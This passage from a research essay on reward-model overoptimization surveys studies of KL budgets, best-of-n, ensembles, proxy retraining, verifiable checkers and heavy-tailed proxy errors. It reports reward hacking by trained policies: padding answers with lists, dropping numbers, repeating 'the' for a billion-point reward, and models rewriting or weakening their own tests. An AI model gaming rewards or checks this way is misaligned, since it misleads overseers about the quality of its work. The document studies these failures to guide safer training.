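- σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards,
- K is the KL budget,
- M is the number of comparisons, and
- p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, which stands for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.

The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit, and each has its own proof.

In the proof for K, the base policy's choice does not depend on the rewards, so the reward of the answer it picks is a normal draw with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality bounds the average of a quantity under a new distribution using its behavior under the old one and the KL between them. Here, it limits the gain to at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Exponential tilting reaches this limit when rewards are normal and the proxy is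 perfect.

The proof for M counts the answers that appear in the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels contain no information about any others, so picking one of the others gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt. Even a policy with access to all their true rewards could at best pick the highest-reward answer, and the highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula allows for prompts where the best answer is outside the comparisons.

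Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to the upper bound. They compare every pair among about √(2M) answers to get a complete ranking. The policy then draws up to e^K of the relevant answers at random and picks the highest-ranked. For large budgets, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound. The same holds with noisy labels if answers are ranked by the fraction of comparisons they win.

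They advise letting the budget K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one allows more divergence without more gain. Under this rule, doubling the data adds 0.7 nats to the budget, and multiplying it by 500 adds about 6.2. If p is 0.01, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the useful budget from 2.6 to 8.7 nats, and a developer who kept the old budget would get 54% of the gain the larger dataset supports. If p is 1, the useful budget rises from 7.1 to 13.3 nats, and a developer who kept the old budget would get 73% of the gain.

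The KL budget grows slowly in nats, as log(pM). But the KL of best-of-n is logarithmic in n, so n can grow in direct proportion to the data. A developer with 500 times as many comparisons should draw about 500 times as many samples, and a cap set at a fixed n quickly becomes too low as the data grows.

The theory has two weaknesses as a guide to caps. First, it does not show true quality falling as optimization increases. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each reward given the comparisons, and optimizing harder against such an estimate does not lower true quality on average. The warning about overoptimization above log(pM) therefore comes from earlier experiments, not from the theorem. Second, the theory assumes that rewards are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models learn general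 features of good answers and apply them to answers that nobody has compared, an ability the theory represents only crudely, through p.

Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by the 70-billion-parameter gold model. They tested the proxies on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For every proxy, they found the n with the highest gold reward and asked how that peak gain depends on M. The table shows how much of the variation in peak gain each of four formulas explains for the smallest proxy, which has 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on noiseless labels.

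| Peak gain grows in line with | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely distinguish between the first two formulas for this proxy, although the predicted formula fit significantly better for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. When Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, about a third of them changed, and the predicted formula explained 95% to 96% of the variation. Exponential tilting gave nearly the same results as best-of-n.

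These results support the predicted height of the peak, but they don't test the advice about where to put the cap, because Aouad and colleagues chose each n by looking at the gold rewards. They also only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool. Nobody has yet tested the law with human preferences or on policies trained with reinforcement learning, which can move much further from the base policy.

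### Combining several reward models

A developer who can't afford a larger reward model or more labels can train several small ones and combine their scores. If the models make different mistakes, then when one scores an answer too highly, the others probably won't. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this approach in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. To imitate disagreement between human labelers, they reversed a quarter of the labels in some runs.

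"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compares three ways of combining several reward models' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, about 8.4 nats, the lowest score and the penalized average showed no overoptimization. The plain average did when labels were noisy, because one model's large overestimate can still raise it. All three methods reached higher gold rewards than single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

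The PPO runs by Coste and colleagues come close to measuring directly how much gold reward is lost to restraint. With a single reward model and noisy labels, they needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward. With either cautious ensemble, a penalty of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced it. So a better proxy increases the reward lost to an unchanged cap, but it also allows a much looser restraint. A developer benefits from this only if they keep adjusting the restraint to the proxy.

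The benefit of taking the lowest score from several reward models depends on the models making different mistakes. Suppose each of five models overrates 10% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all five overrate only 1 in 100,000 bad answers. But if every model overrates the same 5% of bad answers, the lowest score will still be too high for at least that 5%, however many models the developer adds.

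Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found many shared mistakes of this kind. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds, and turned each into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for each size and task had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons but disagreed about optimized answers. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

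Drawing the ensemble from several pretraining runs improved the results. In best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries, a larger reward model used as the judge rated the selected summary above the base policy's 85.3% of the time when a single 3-billion-parameter reward model made the selection. The figure was 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five. In reinforcement learning, quality as measured by this judge declined least often with the more diverse ensembles. The measured decline was greater when the judge was a separate language model not trained on the preference data, which suggests that a judge trained on the same comparisons shares some of the proxies' errors.

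Even the diverse ensembles had errors that the policy could exploit. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers in list format rose to about half, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Every reward model scored these changes favorably. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the models give similar scores far from their training data because they all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Disagreement between the models is therefore a poor warning sign in the regions where optimization takes the policy.

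They conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. They are more pessimistic than Coste and colleagues, partly because they used human preference data and looked for specific kinds of bad answers, whereas Coste and colleagues generated their labels with the same gold model that judged the results. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the general reason by proving that a growing ensemble averages away independent errors but converges to whatever bias its members share. An ensemble therefore moves the peak outward until the shared errors dominate, and a developer still needs to know where that happens.

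### Retraining the proxy along the way

Developers can also replace the proxy during training. They optimize for a while, collect labels on the new policy's answers, train a new reward model on those labels and continue optimizing against it. This addresses the mismatch that develops between the optimized answers and the reward model's training data.

Gao and colleagues calculated what their formula implies for this method, on two assumptions: α and β stay the same in every round, and the distances d covered in the rounds add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gold reward is k times the reward for one short round:

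R = k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining adds βd log k compared with a single long round. This gain offsets only the bending of the curve and does not affect losses from ordinary noise in the proxy.

The formula also implies that both the height of the peak and its distance from the base policy grow k-fold. With four rounds, a peak at 10 nats moves to 160 nats. A developer who retrains but keeps a total budget of 10 nats gains 2.4 times as much as before, which is 60% of the gain at the new peak. These figures are probably optimistic for large k. The fitted curve has infinite slope at zero, so on paper a developer could gain without limit by making the rounds ever shorter, but Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail below some minimum distance.

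Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried repeated retraining on two tasks with no simple measure of success. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with the stronger model Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert judge, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The proxy was a copy of the weaker model that learned from the expert's written critiques and scores. For comparison, Ye and Benton also trained directly on the expert's scores, which raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans.

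Without any retraining, the best result before overoptimization set in recovered 8% of that improvement for stories and 39% for plans. Stopping at the peak was still right, since further optimization against the same proxy made the work worse. But even when a cap gives up little compared with the best result a poor proxy allows, the system can still perform far worse than it would with better supervision.

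Retraining the story proxy gave very different results depending on what it learned from:

- A proxy that learned only to predict the expert's score was overoptimized within 200 training steps in every round. Each update brought it back into agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon collapsed again.
- A proxy that received the same amount of data but learned to reproduce the expert's full critique and score recovered the whole improvement over several rounds of 800 steps.
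- A proxy that received grading rubrics in its prompt, and no further training, recovered up to 35%. Nearly all of that came before the second update.

The assumption that α and β stay constant from round to round clearly fails for the rubrics, where later rounds added little. It may be more accurate for the full critiques. Ye and Benton also found overoptimization hard to reverse, so a developer can't safely overshoot and rely on the next update to fix it. They ran only one or two seeds per method, and a language model played the expert, so the exact percentages could change in a larger study. The Qwen3-8B runs had no KL penalty. The developers instead limited how long they trained on each version of the proxy, which caps each round but not the total distance.

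### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks the proxy can be nearly exact. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, and a test suite can check code by running it. If a checker made no errors, more optimization would never lower the rate of correct answers, and a cap would give up all the improvement beyond it.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much that can be in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if at least one answer was correct, which gives the score a perfect checker would achieve. They also let a reward model or a majority vote choose the answer. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 128 competition math problems. The second row shows the selection method that improved most.

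| How the answer is chosen | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 82.9% | 98.4% |
| Reward model or vote | 40.5% | 41.4% |

A cap at n = 100 loses 15.5 percentage points with the perfect checker and 0.9 points with the other methods. Both rows use the same policy and samples, so the whole difference comes from the proxy. Lucky guesses seem to explain little of the difference. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers to easier math problems, and over 90% were sound.

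The perfect checker for these math problems needed the known answers, which a real user wouldn't have. But programmers often have tests they can use to check solutions. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, a model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts.

A cap lowers performance mainly on hard problems. Suppose the base policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make correct answers at most 100 times as likely, so it solves the problem at most 1% of the time, and best-of-100 does about equally well. A KL budget of 4.6 nats, the same as the quantilizer's KL, would allow a success rate of up to 57%. Limiting density ratios protects against rare, terrible answers, but it also limits how often the policy can give correct answers that are rare under the base policy. A designer with an exact checker has less reason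 to accept that tradeoff, provided that correct answers can't be harmful in ways the checker ignores.

### Reasoning training without a fixed anchor

Developers who use such checkers to train models to reason often omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for this kind of training, has no KL term in its objective. *UloRL* (2025) follows it in removing the term, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses the same method with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer matches the correct one. The rationale, according to *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), is that moving away from the initial model is acceptable in reasoning training.

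These methods still restrain each update. They compare the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) with its probability under the policy that generated the training answers. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, the objective stops rewarding increases once this ratio rises above 1.28 and decreases once it falls below 0.8. This limits the speed of change but not the total, because the policy used for comparison is updated during training. Ten updates at the upper limit would make a token about twelve times as likely.

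Other developers keep the penalty but change the reference policy they measure it from. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover later work, describes one such method, prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). With a fixed reference policy, training stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL penalty grows until it outweighs the reward. ProRL therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy being trained.

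*Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains why a restraint can still be useful when rewards are verifiable. When its researchers simply continued a run, scores on a set of programming problems suddenly dropped. In other runs, improvement stopped while the KL rose sharply. Resetting the reference policy and the optimizer's state restored stability and allowed further progress. Because they reset both together, the result doesn't show how much of the recovery came from the new reference.

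Repeatedly resetting the reference policy makes a cap much weaker. If distances, measured as the square root of KL divergence, add up as Gao and colleagues assume, five rounds of 10 nats each take the policy to 250 nats from where it started. The penalty can still stabilize training, but it no longer keeps the model's behavior close to the original, and a mild optimizer needs that closeness.

Developers drop or reset the penalty, which is fair evidence that a fixed one hinders long reasoning training but doesn't show how much it reduces accuracy. DAPO also changed several other things, including how it selects prompts, weights tokens and penalizes overlong answers, so we can't attribute all of its results to the missing KL term. A proper measurement would compare accuracy across otherwise identical runs at several KL budgets, as Gao and colleagues did for learned reward models.

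### When the checker is wrong

The case for loosening a cap also depends on how exact the checker is. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that could give different results for the same code. Removing those problems barely changed their overall results, but unreliable tests become a bigger risk with more attempts. If a wrong solution passes by luck 1% of the time, 250 wrong attempts have a 92% chance of at least one pass.

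Tests can also reject correct programs. Of 122 programming contest problems with known solutions in Python, 35 had at least one supposedly correct solution that failed the tests. Some tests accepted only one of several valid outputs, and others used inputs that the problem statement ruled out. Optimizing against such tests rewards solutions that happen to match their quirks.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that verifiable rewards are objective but narrow. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same score to a valid derivation and to a guess with invented reasoning. A model that can use tools may be able to rewrite the tests. Farquhar and colleagues measured a related failure, in which a model wrote easy tests for its own code and those tests ran unaltered. It is much harder to get an invalid proof past a formal proof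 checker, but the checker cannot verify that the formal statement captures what the user wanted to prove.

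## What heavy-tailed proxy errors change

Part of premise 6 is that the errors of learned reward models and automatic checkers resemble the ones in the experiments. Their average size matters, but so does how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If very large errors are rare enough, more optimization keeps raising true quality, and any cap gives up some of that improvement. If they are more common, outputs with large errors eventually fill the top of the proxy ranking, and further optimization doesn't improve true quality.

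The simplest way to study this is to write

proxy score = true quality + error

and to assume that quality and error are independent across the base policy's answers.

### Normal errors produce no peak

When both parts follow normal distributions with an average of zero, Gao and colleagues show that an answer's expected true quality is a fixed share of its proxy score:

expected true quality = proxy score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

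where Var is the variance. If quality has a variance of 3 and error a variance of 1, the share is three quarters. An answer with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected true quality of 3, and the remaining 1 is error. Exponential tilting gives these averages:

| KL (nats) | Proxy score | True quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 32 | 16 | 12 | 4 |

In this model, true quality keeps rising with optimization. A cap at 2 nats keeps half the gain available at 8 nats and a quarter of the gain at 32. For best-of-n, a cap at n = 100 keeps about 65% of the gain at n = 10,000. The proxy exaggerates the improvement by a third throughout, but a developer who stops early for that reason only loses quality.

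The measured gold curves turn down, so this model can't describe them. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise in their proxies had a different distribution or something besides independent noise contributed to the downturn.

### Heavy-tailed errors bring quality back to where it started

A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Lognormal and power-law distributions have heavy tails, while normal and bounded distributions have light ones. If the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², for example, a value above 100 has a 98% chance of also being above 101. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values more than four standard deviations above the average are also more than five above it.

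*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), a forum post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, explains how the tail determines what makes up a high proxy score. If quality and error are both standard normal, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to be an even split, 3 and 3, as to come entirely from one of them. If both instead have a heavy-tailed density proportional to e^(−√|x|), a score of 100 is about 60 times as likely to come entirely from one of them as to be an even split.

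With heavy tails, a very high score comes almost entirely from either quality or error. If error has the heavier tail, the source is nearly always error. The answer's true quality is then no better than average, because the error alone was enough to put it at the top.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for an optimizer that picks at random among the answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold t. As t rises, average true quality returns to the base policy's average under these conditions:

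- Quality and error are independent, and quality has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed.
- Quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. For some p > 1, t^p times the chance that quality exceeds t becomes negligible next to the chance that error exceeds t.

A quantilizer picks at random above a threshold, so the theorem also describes a quantilizer as q goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors have a tail lighter than every exponential, average true quality instead grows without limit, as long as quality itself has no upper limit.

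They call the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The outcome is less severe than the name implies. When error is independent of quality, selection can't push average quality below the base level, because for any given error, a better answer is more likely to clear the threshold.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples. They drew quality from a normal or a mildly heavy-tailed distribution and gave it twice the standard deviation of the error, so that most of the variation in the proxy came from quality. With normal errors, true quality kept rising. They also paired each of the two quality distributions with three heavy-tailed error distributions. In five of the six combinations, true quality rose at first and began to decline around n = 100 or n = 1,000. In the sixth,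 it peaked much later. With an even more extreme error distribution, which has infinite variance, optimization never raised true quality.

Independent errors can therefore produce the familiar rise and fall if their distribution has a heavy enough tail. In the five combinations with an early peak, capping n at 1,000 would have lost almost nothing.

This depends on the tail of quality as well as the tail of error. If quality has the heavier tail, extreme selection finds excellent plans, and a cap can give up a great deal of value. Suppose that a typical plan is worth 1, one plan in 100,000 is worth a million, and the proxy has no error. The base policy averages about 11. A 0.1-quantilizer raises the chance of the excellent plan tenfold and averages about 101, whereas a maximizer gets a million. The value of research ideas and investments may well be distributed like this. Kwa and colleagues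 give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed, and point out that cutting off extreme rewards would leave it with no reason to take huge gains or losses into account.

### A policy can collect huge errors at almost no KL

A threshold is a crude model of training, so Kwa and colleagues also studied policies that stay close to the base policy in KL divergence. They prove that if the base policy's proxy scores have a heavy tail and a finite average, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy within that limit has an average proxy score at least as high as the target. The proof doesn't require error and quality to be independent.

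The construction is simple. Suppose that the base policy's answers score above 10,000 with a probability of 10⁻⁸. A new policy raises that probability to 1% and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its average proxy score rises by at least about 100, and its KL is

0.01 × log(0.01 / 10⁻⁸) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.13 nats.

The policy's KL is less than that of best-of-2, which is at most 0.19 nats. 99% of the policy's answers are ordinary, and the other 1% have high scores because of proxy errors. If those errors are independent of quality, average true quality doesn't change.

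A tighter KL budget does not help. If the tail follows the 1/x² rule, scores above a million have a base probability of 10⁻¹². Raising that to one in 10,000 again adds at least 100 to the average proxy score, but with a KL of only 0.0017 nats. Under an exponential tail, which is not heavy, the same increase to one in 10,000 would require a KL of 0.18 nats. Even if scores above 10,000 had the same base probability of 10⁻⁸ under both tails, scores above a million would be much rarer under the exponential one.

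The theorem applies to language models because they generate an answer one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. If true quality has a light tail, a very small KL keeps its average close to the base policy's level. For normally distributed quality, a KL of 0.0017 nats can change the average by at most 0.06 standard deviations. The proxy score can therefore grow very large while true quality stays near the base level.

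A 0.1-quantilizer can raise the probability of a score above 10,000 at most tenfold, yet its KL of 2.3 nats is about 18 times that of the policy that exploits the errors. KL therefore makes the more dangerous policy look milder. The exploiting policy's chi-squared divergence, about 10,000, does reflect the danger, but a chi-squared limit works only if the proxy's variance is finite, which it isn't under the 1/x² rule. A cap on density ratios works whenever the proxy's average is finite.

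*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this comparison to the other Rényi divergences, which are stricter than KL. For tails that shrink like e^(−x^θ), which are heavy when θ is below 1, the paper proves that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the average proxy score finite, which a KL budget does not. The best-of-n proxy score grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ). With θ = ½, going from 100 to 10,000 samples can quadruple it, while normally distributed scores rise by about half. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than KL penalties did.

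When errors are independent and have a heavier tail than quality, true quality falls back to the base level under strong selection, so a cap forgoes less than it would with normal errors. This supports the conclusion that a cap forgoes little. But heavy-tailed errors also make a KL budget a poor way to impose the cap. That weakens premise 4, which treats a KL budget as mild optimization. A designer who expects such errors should limit density ratios or the number of samples instead.

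### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem proves that these policies exist but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think true quality would probably end up near the base level if a developer capped KL at a fixed value. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors, and how large those errors are. Once the average proxy score is very high, quality contributes almost nothing to it, so the system can raise the score further by giving up quality and using the KL for larger errors. If the developer used a fixed KL penalty instead of a cap, they consider it more likely that proxy score and KL would both grow without limit, and true quality might grow too.

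They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO. They treated a reward model's score as true quality and created the proxy by adding a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the answer contained the word "the". The training software adjusted the KL penalty to target a fixed KL. Midway through training, the model still wrote reasonable text with somewhat more "the"s than usual. Later, it produced long strings of the word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion.

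The experiment shows that ordinary training can find and exploit a heavy tail despite an adaptive KL penalty, at least when the exploit is easy to discover gradually. Kwa and colleagues note that limiting the size of each reward, as some developers do, would have prevented this. A commenter on an earlier version of their work argued that rewards large enough to change a policy would be obvious outliers in the training records. One of the researchers agreed that it was too strong to call detection impossible, but worried about future training methods whose rewards people can't inspect.

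### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They generated 16,000 short texts with Llama 7B-chat and scored them with Starling. The scores were approximately normal, with no sign of a heavy upper tail. They also scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. The Pythia model's scores looked normal, but Starling's had a tail that was heavier than normal and might still be light. They gave more weight to the result for the Llama texts because text from a chat model is closer to what a base policy would produce.

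Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring texts with a method designed for attacking language models. The best text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama's probability of producing it was about e^(−1340). A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL of 13 nats and an average score only about 0.02 higher. In the heavy-tailed construction, by contrast, a policy can achieve a large gain in average score with a small KL.

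These measurements are of the proxy score, but the theorem about a return to base quality is about the error. A light-tailed proxy strongly suggests light-tailed error, since quality would otherwise have to cancel the error at the extremes. But 16,000 samples are far too few to show what happens in answers that appear once in a billion, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

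More recent reward models give similar results. For the main example in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) completed each of two partial answers to a competition math problem 5,000 times and scored the results with Skywork-Reward-V2. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Li and colleagues use this tail pattern to predict the best-of-n proxy score from a small sample, which helps decide how many answers to generate but doesn't predict true quality.

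*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives reasons to be careful with such measurements. Zhou scored the toxicity of text from four language models and estimated the tail index, a number that is positive for power-law tails and zero for exponential and normal ones. The estimates at first ranged from 0.9 to 1.2, which would indicate very heavy tails. But the scores were probabilities, which can't exceed 1, and many of the most toxic texts scored just below that limit. When Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the tail index at the highest scores was between −0.18 and 0.

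Small samples caused another false alarm. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one of the models seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a tail distribution or check whether their estimates stayed stable as the threshold changed. Even a tail index of zero would not rule out tails heavy enough for the KL theorem, because lognormal distributions have such tails and an index of zero.

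The evidence so far favors light-tailed errors for reward models that score single texts. Kwa and colleagues expect heavy-tailed errors to become more likely as training uses other sources of reward, because heavy tails are common in real-world quantities. An agent rewarded by profit, sales or page views could find a bug in the accounting that yields more reward than all its legitimate work. The measurements here don't cover such rewards.

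### Light-tailed errors can still produce a peak

If reward models have light tails, something else must explain why true quality peaks in experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the cause is that error and quality are not independent. Optimizing for high error may produce text with features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. They also mention two less likely explanations: a better search would find heavy tails in open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

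A critical review posted under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argues against independence more generally. The reviewer expects extremal failure, where the proxy stops tracking the goal outside ordinary situations. For example, an expert usually judges a research proposal well, but judges badly if it contains extremely clever manipulation. Such an error depends on the proposal's content, and the reviewer does not expect it to behave like random noise.

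Even mild dependence between error and quality can stop quality from growing as selection gets stronger. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A very high proxy score then almost always belongs to an answer of middling quality with a large error, because better answers have no error to raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality falls to zero under extreme selection, but it actually approaches 1, since answers at the top of the middling range need slightly less error to reach the threshold. In either case, making the proxy more accurate for the best answers removes the unlimited growth in quality that independent normal errors would give.

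The theorem that Kwa and colleagues prove for a KL penalty of strength β also needs a stronger condition than they state. When error and quality are independent, exponential tilting acts on each separately, because e^((quality + error)/β) is the product of e^(quality/β) and e^(error/β). True quality therefore rises exactly as if the proxy had no error, and the error only adds to the KL divergence. They conclude that quality grows without limit as β shrinks, for any light-tailed error. But their definition of light tails includes exponential ones, and with such an error e^(error/β) has an infinite average once β is small enough, so no optimal policy exists. The conclusion holds if both tails are lighter than every exponential, as normal tails are.

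*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on dependence. Brown and colleagues had generated 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, mostly in mathematics and programming. Yano and colleagues scored these answers with six highly ranked reward models and compared the scores of correct and incorrect answers.

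Correct answers had the higher average score, but incorrect answers often had the larger variance. Best-of-n returns a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores every incorrect one. As the number of samples grows, the difference in variance comes to matter more than the difference in averages. Yano and colleagues derive four patterns for normally distributed scores.

| Higher average score | Wider spread | Accuracy as n grows |
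|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises toward 100% |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Rises, then falls toward zero |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises toward 100% |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | Falls toward zero |

In the second pattern, overoptimization occurs without any heavy tail. The outcome is worse than with independent heavy-tailed errors, because accuracy falls far below the base policy's. A cap here preserves quality the base policy already had.

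Yano and colleagues estimate where the best incorrect answer catches up as

n* = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

If the averages differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 90. If the standard deviations differ by 0.4 instead, n* is about 1,100. The right cap is therefore very sensitive to the difference in standard deviations, which is hard to estimate.

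They turned the formula into a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. During sampling, the rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher average contains the correct answers. If the lower one has the wider spread, the rule stops at n*, but never before 32 samples. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) also models each prompt's scores as a mixture of two normals, and its appendix gives evidence that this is reasonable.

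Yano and colleagues report detailed results for RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, the reward model with the most frequent declines in accuracy. Where accuracy declined with n, the rule achieved higher accuracy than ordinary best-of-n and used far fewer samples. Where accuracy kept rising, the rule did not help, and stopping early can only reduce accuracy in those cases. The rule's assumption about the two groups was wrong for 11% of the problems, where incorrect answers had the higher average score. The rule still strengthens premise 3, which assumes that designers can locate the peak, because it uses only proxy scores. But it applies to problems with right and wrong answers, and it depends on the scores separating into two recognizable groups.

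### Best-of-Tails and a different meaning of "heavy tail"

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, also use the shape of the proxy score distribution to decide how hard to optimize, but they define a heavy tail differently. They rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, so no score can be extreme in the sense of the theorems above. They call a prompt heavy-tailed if many of its answers score close to 1. They model the chance that an answer scores within u of the top as u^(1/κ), where a larger κ means a heavier tail.

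| κ | Answers scoring above 0.9 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.001% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.83 |

Hsu and colleagues would call the tail heavy at κ = 5, where high scores are common. Kwa and colleagues use the term when enormous scores are rare but still common enough to make KL budgets fail. A reader who combined the two papers and missed this difference could wrongly conclude that KL budgets fail when a score is bounded and many answers are good.

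Their method, Best-of-Tails, works as follows for each prompt:

1. Draw N answers and score them with the proxy.
2. Estimate κ from the highest √N scores, by measuring how their distances from the top compare.
3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a reference value such as the median κ across prompts.
4. Give each answer a weight of (1 + (α − 1)r/λ)^(1/(α−1)), where r is its score and λ sets the strength of the restraint, and pick an answer at random in proportion to these weights.

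When κ is small, α is close to 1 and the weights grow exponentially with the score, as in exponential tilting. When κ is large, α approaches 2 and the weights grow only linearly, as in pessimistic sampling. Hsu and colleagues derive this rule from an upper bound on how far a method falls short of the best possible quality. Steep weights are necessary to find high scores when those scores are rare, but when they are common, the added risk from the proxy's errors outweighs the benefit of steep weights.

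Based on the table, a simpler reason for restraint when κ is large may be that selection can't raise the proxy score much. Even perfect selection can add only 0.17 when the average score is 0.83, compared with up to 0.83 when κ = 0.2. Restraint therefore gives up the most potential gain on prompts where the base policy rarely produces a high-scoring answer, which are often the hard ones.

Hsu and colleagues tested three base policies of 2 to 7 billion parameters with four reward models, using up to 1,024 samples. The tasks were school math, competition math, and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. Accuracy under best-of-n typically rose and then fell. Pessimistic sampling avoided the fall but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than pessimistic sampling, and its accuracy did not decline. The three methods behaved similarly on AlpacaFarm's open-ended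 prompts, where another reward model served as the judge.

The early plateau of pessimistic sampling is direct evidence that a fixed restraint can lose quality that a more flexible one would keep. Best-of-Tails still needs a developer to choose λ and κ₀, and Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 samples. The estimate can also be wrong if the scores form several clusters, as they do in Yano and colleagues' model of correct and incorrect answers. Nor can a developer tell from κ which answers have the high scores. If nearly all the high-scoring answers are correct, linear weights will sometimes pick a low-scoring wrong answer that best-of-n would have avoided.

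## Whether the curves say anything about catastrophic outcomes

Premise 6 also assumes that the stakes in real use resemble those in the experiments. In most of them, the worst result was a useless answer that nobody acted on. An agent that runs commands, moves money or manages equipment can do damage that no number of good answers would make up for. Even a tiny chance of such damage can determine how much optimization is worthwhile.

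### Why an average score hides rare disasters

Gao and colleagues scaled their gold scores to a variance of one. If optimization produces an answer ten standard deviations below the average once in 100,000 prompts, the average gold score falls by 0.0001, far too little to notice on a curve. The gold score also depends only on the text of the prompt and answer, not on what happens when somebody follows the advice or runs the code.

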